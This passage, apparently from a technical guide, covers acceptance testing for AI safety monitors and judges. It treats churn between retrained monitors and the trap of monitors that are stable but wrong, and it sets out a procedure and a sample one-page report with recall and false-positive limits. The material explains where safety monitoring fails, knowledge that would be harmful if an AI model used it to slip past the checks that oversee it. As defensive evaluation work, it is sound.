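Even at the low flip rate Khatri measured on prompts, 76 of 100,000 verdicts would change. If the monitor had flagged 1,000 of the prompts, about 38 of those flags would disappear.

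The code around a fixed model can also change. Liu found that an update to a benchmark's regrading command caused it to misread four files of stored conversations. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the command neither stopped nor reported that the scores were invalid. Freezing a model, like fixing its seed, makes its labels repeatable but doesn't make them less arbitrary.

### Why stability can't be the only requirement

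A requirement for low churn favours monitors that rarely flag anything. Two monitors can disagree only about items that at least one of them flags, so churn can't exceed the sum of their flag rates. Any monitor that flags 0.25% of transcripts will meet a churn limit of 0.5%, even if it picks those transcripts at random. The monitor from the first section that flags nothing has no churn.

Positive agreement exposes random flags, but a monitor that flags everything gets a perfect score of 1. A judge that gives almost every item the same score also looks repeatable. The new Mistral version in Zhang and Yang's study gave 93% of proposals the same score, so two unrelated sets of scores with that distribution would match on at least 86% of proposals.

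*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gives examples of moderators that are stable but wrong. On seven safety benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, and OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones. In every test that Hu repeated with three seeds, the standard deviation of these error rates was at most 1.2 percentage points. Hu didn't retrain the models and had them choose their most probable answer each time, so changing the seed could have little effect. A team that selected moderators by repeatability alone would still have accepted both.

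An acceptance test should therefore set a minimum recall and a maximum false-positive rate, and compare stability only among the monitors that meet both.

### An acceptance procedure

1. Write down what the team will do with the signal, which errors it can tolerate and how much instability would change its decision. Do this before looking at any results.
2. Collect a large random sample of traffic and a separate set of labeled harmful and harmless transcripts. With 400 harmful transcripts, a recall of 80% has a standard error of 2 points. If the recall limit is 78%, that is too imprecise, and the team needs more.
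3. Test the model it intends to deploy, at its operating threshold. Require the lower end of the interval for recall and the upper end of the interval for the false-positive rate to meet the limits.
4. Run the whole learning process again about 30 times, including threshold choice. Apply the same limits to each replicate and count how many pass. If 30 runs are too expensive, report the smaller number and the wider interval for the pass rate.
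5. Compare the replicates' flags with those of the deployed model on the random sample. Have reviewers check how often flags are right when most replicates repeat them and when few do.
6. Score the same stored inputs again under the batch sizes, number formats and software that the deployed system will use. For a judge, also repeat the sampling.
7. Choose the permitted uses from the results.

| Result | Decision |
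|---|---|
| The deployed model misses a limit | Reject it, however stable it is |
| It passes, but many replicates fail | Allow this frozen model, and require the full test after every retraining |
| It and nearly all replicates pass, but their flags differ | Allow it for estimating rates if the flag rate is steady, and have people review flags before acting on them |
| It and nearly all replicates pass, and their flags agree | Allow it for individual decisions if the flags are right often enough |

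The team should keep the old monitor and a sample of its traffic whenever it deploys a new one, so that it can run both monitors on the old and new traffic. Liu recommends using a fixed version of the grading code and publishing how many results change when a new version grades the old data.

### A one-page report

The entries below describe a hypothetical monitor. A team can replace them with its own entries and should write "not tested" where it has no result.

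| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Choosing transcripts for human review |
| Monitor | Version 4, with a threshold of 0.83 |
| Test data | 100,000 random transcripts, 400 labeled harmful and 20,000 labeled harmless ones, none used in training |
| What varied | Training conversations, seed and threshold |
| What stayed fixed | Labeling instructions, monitored model and test data |
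| Number of replicates | 30 |
| Churn among flagged items | The deployed model raised 1,000 flags. On average, 220 were missing from a replicate, which raised 210 others |
| Agreement | Positive agreement of 0.78, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 0.82 that covers both transcripts and replicates |
| Recall at the operating threshold | 84% for the deployed model (95% interval 80 to 87%), and 78 to 87% across replicates. The minimum is 75% |
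| False-positive rate | 0.9% for the deployed model, and 0.7 to 1.1% across replicates. The maximum is 1.2% |
| Replicates that met both limits | 30 of 30 |
| Serving configuration | Model and software versions, hardware, bfloat16, batches of up to 16. Scoring again changed 0.05% of verdicts |
| Outputs not scored | 0.2%, mostly because the transcript was too long |
| Change from the previous version | On the same old traffic, version 3 flagged 0.94% and version 4 flagged 1.00% |
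| Decision | Approved for review queues. Not approved for automatic suspension, because replicates often drop individual flags |
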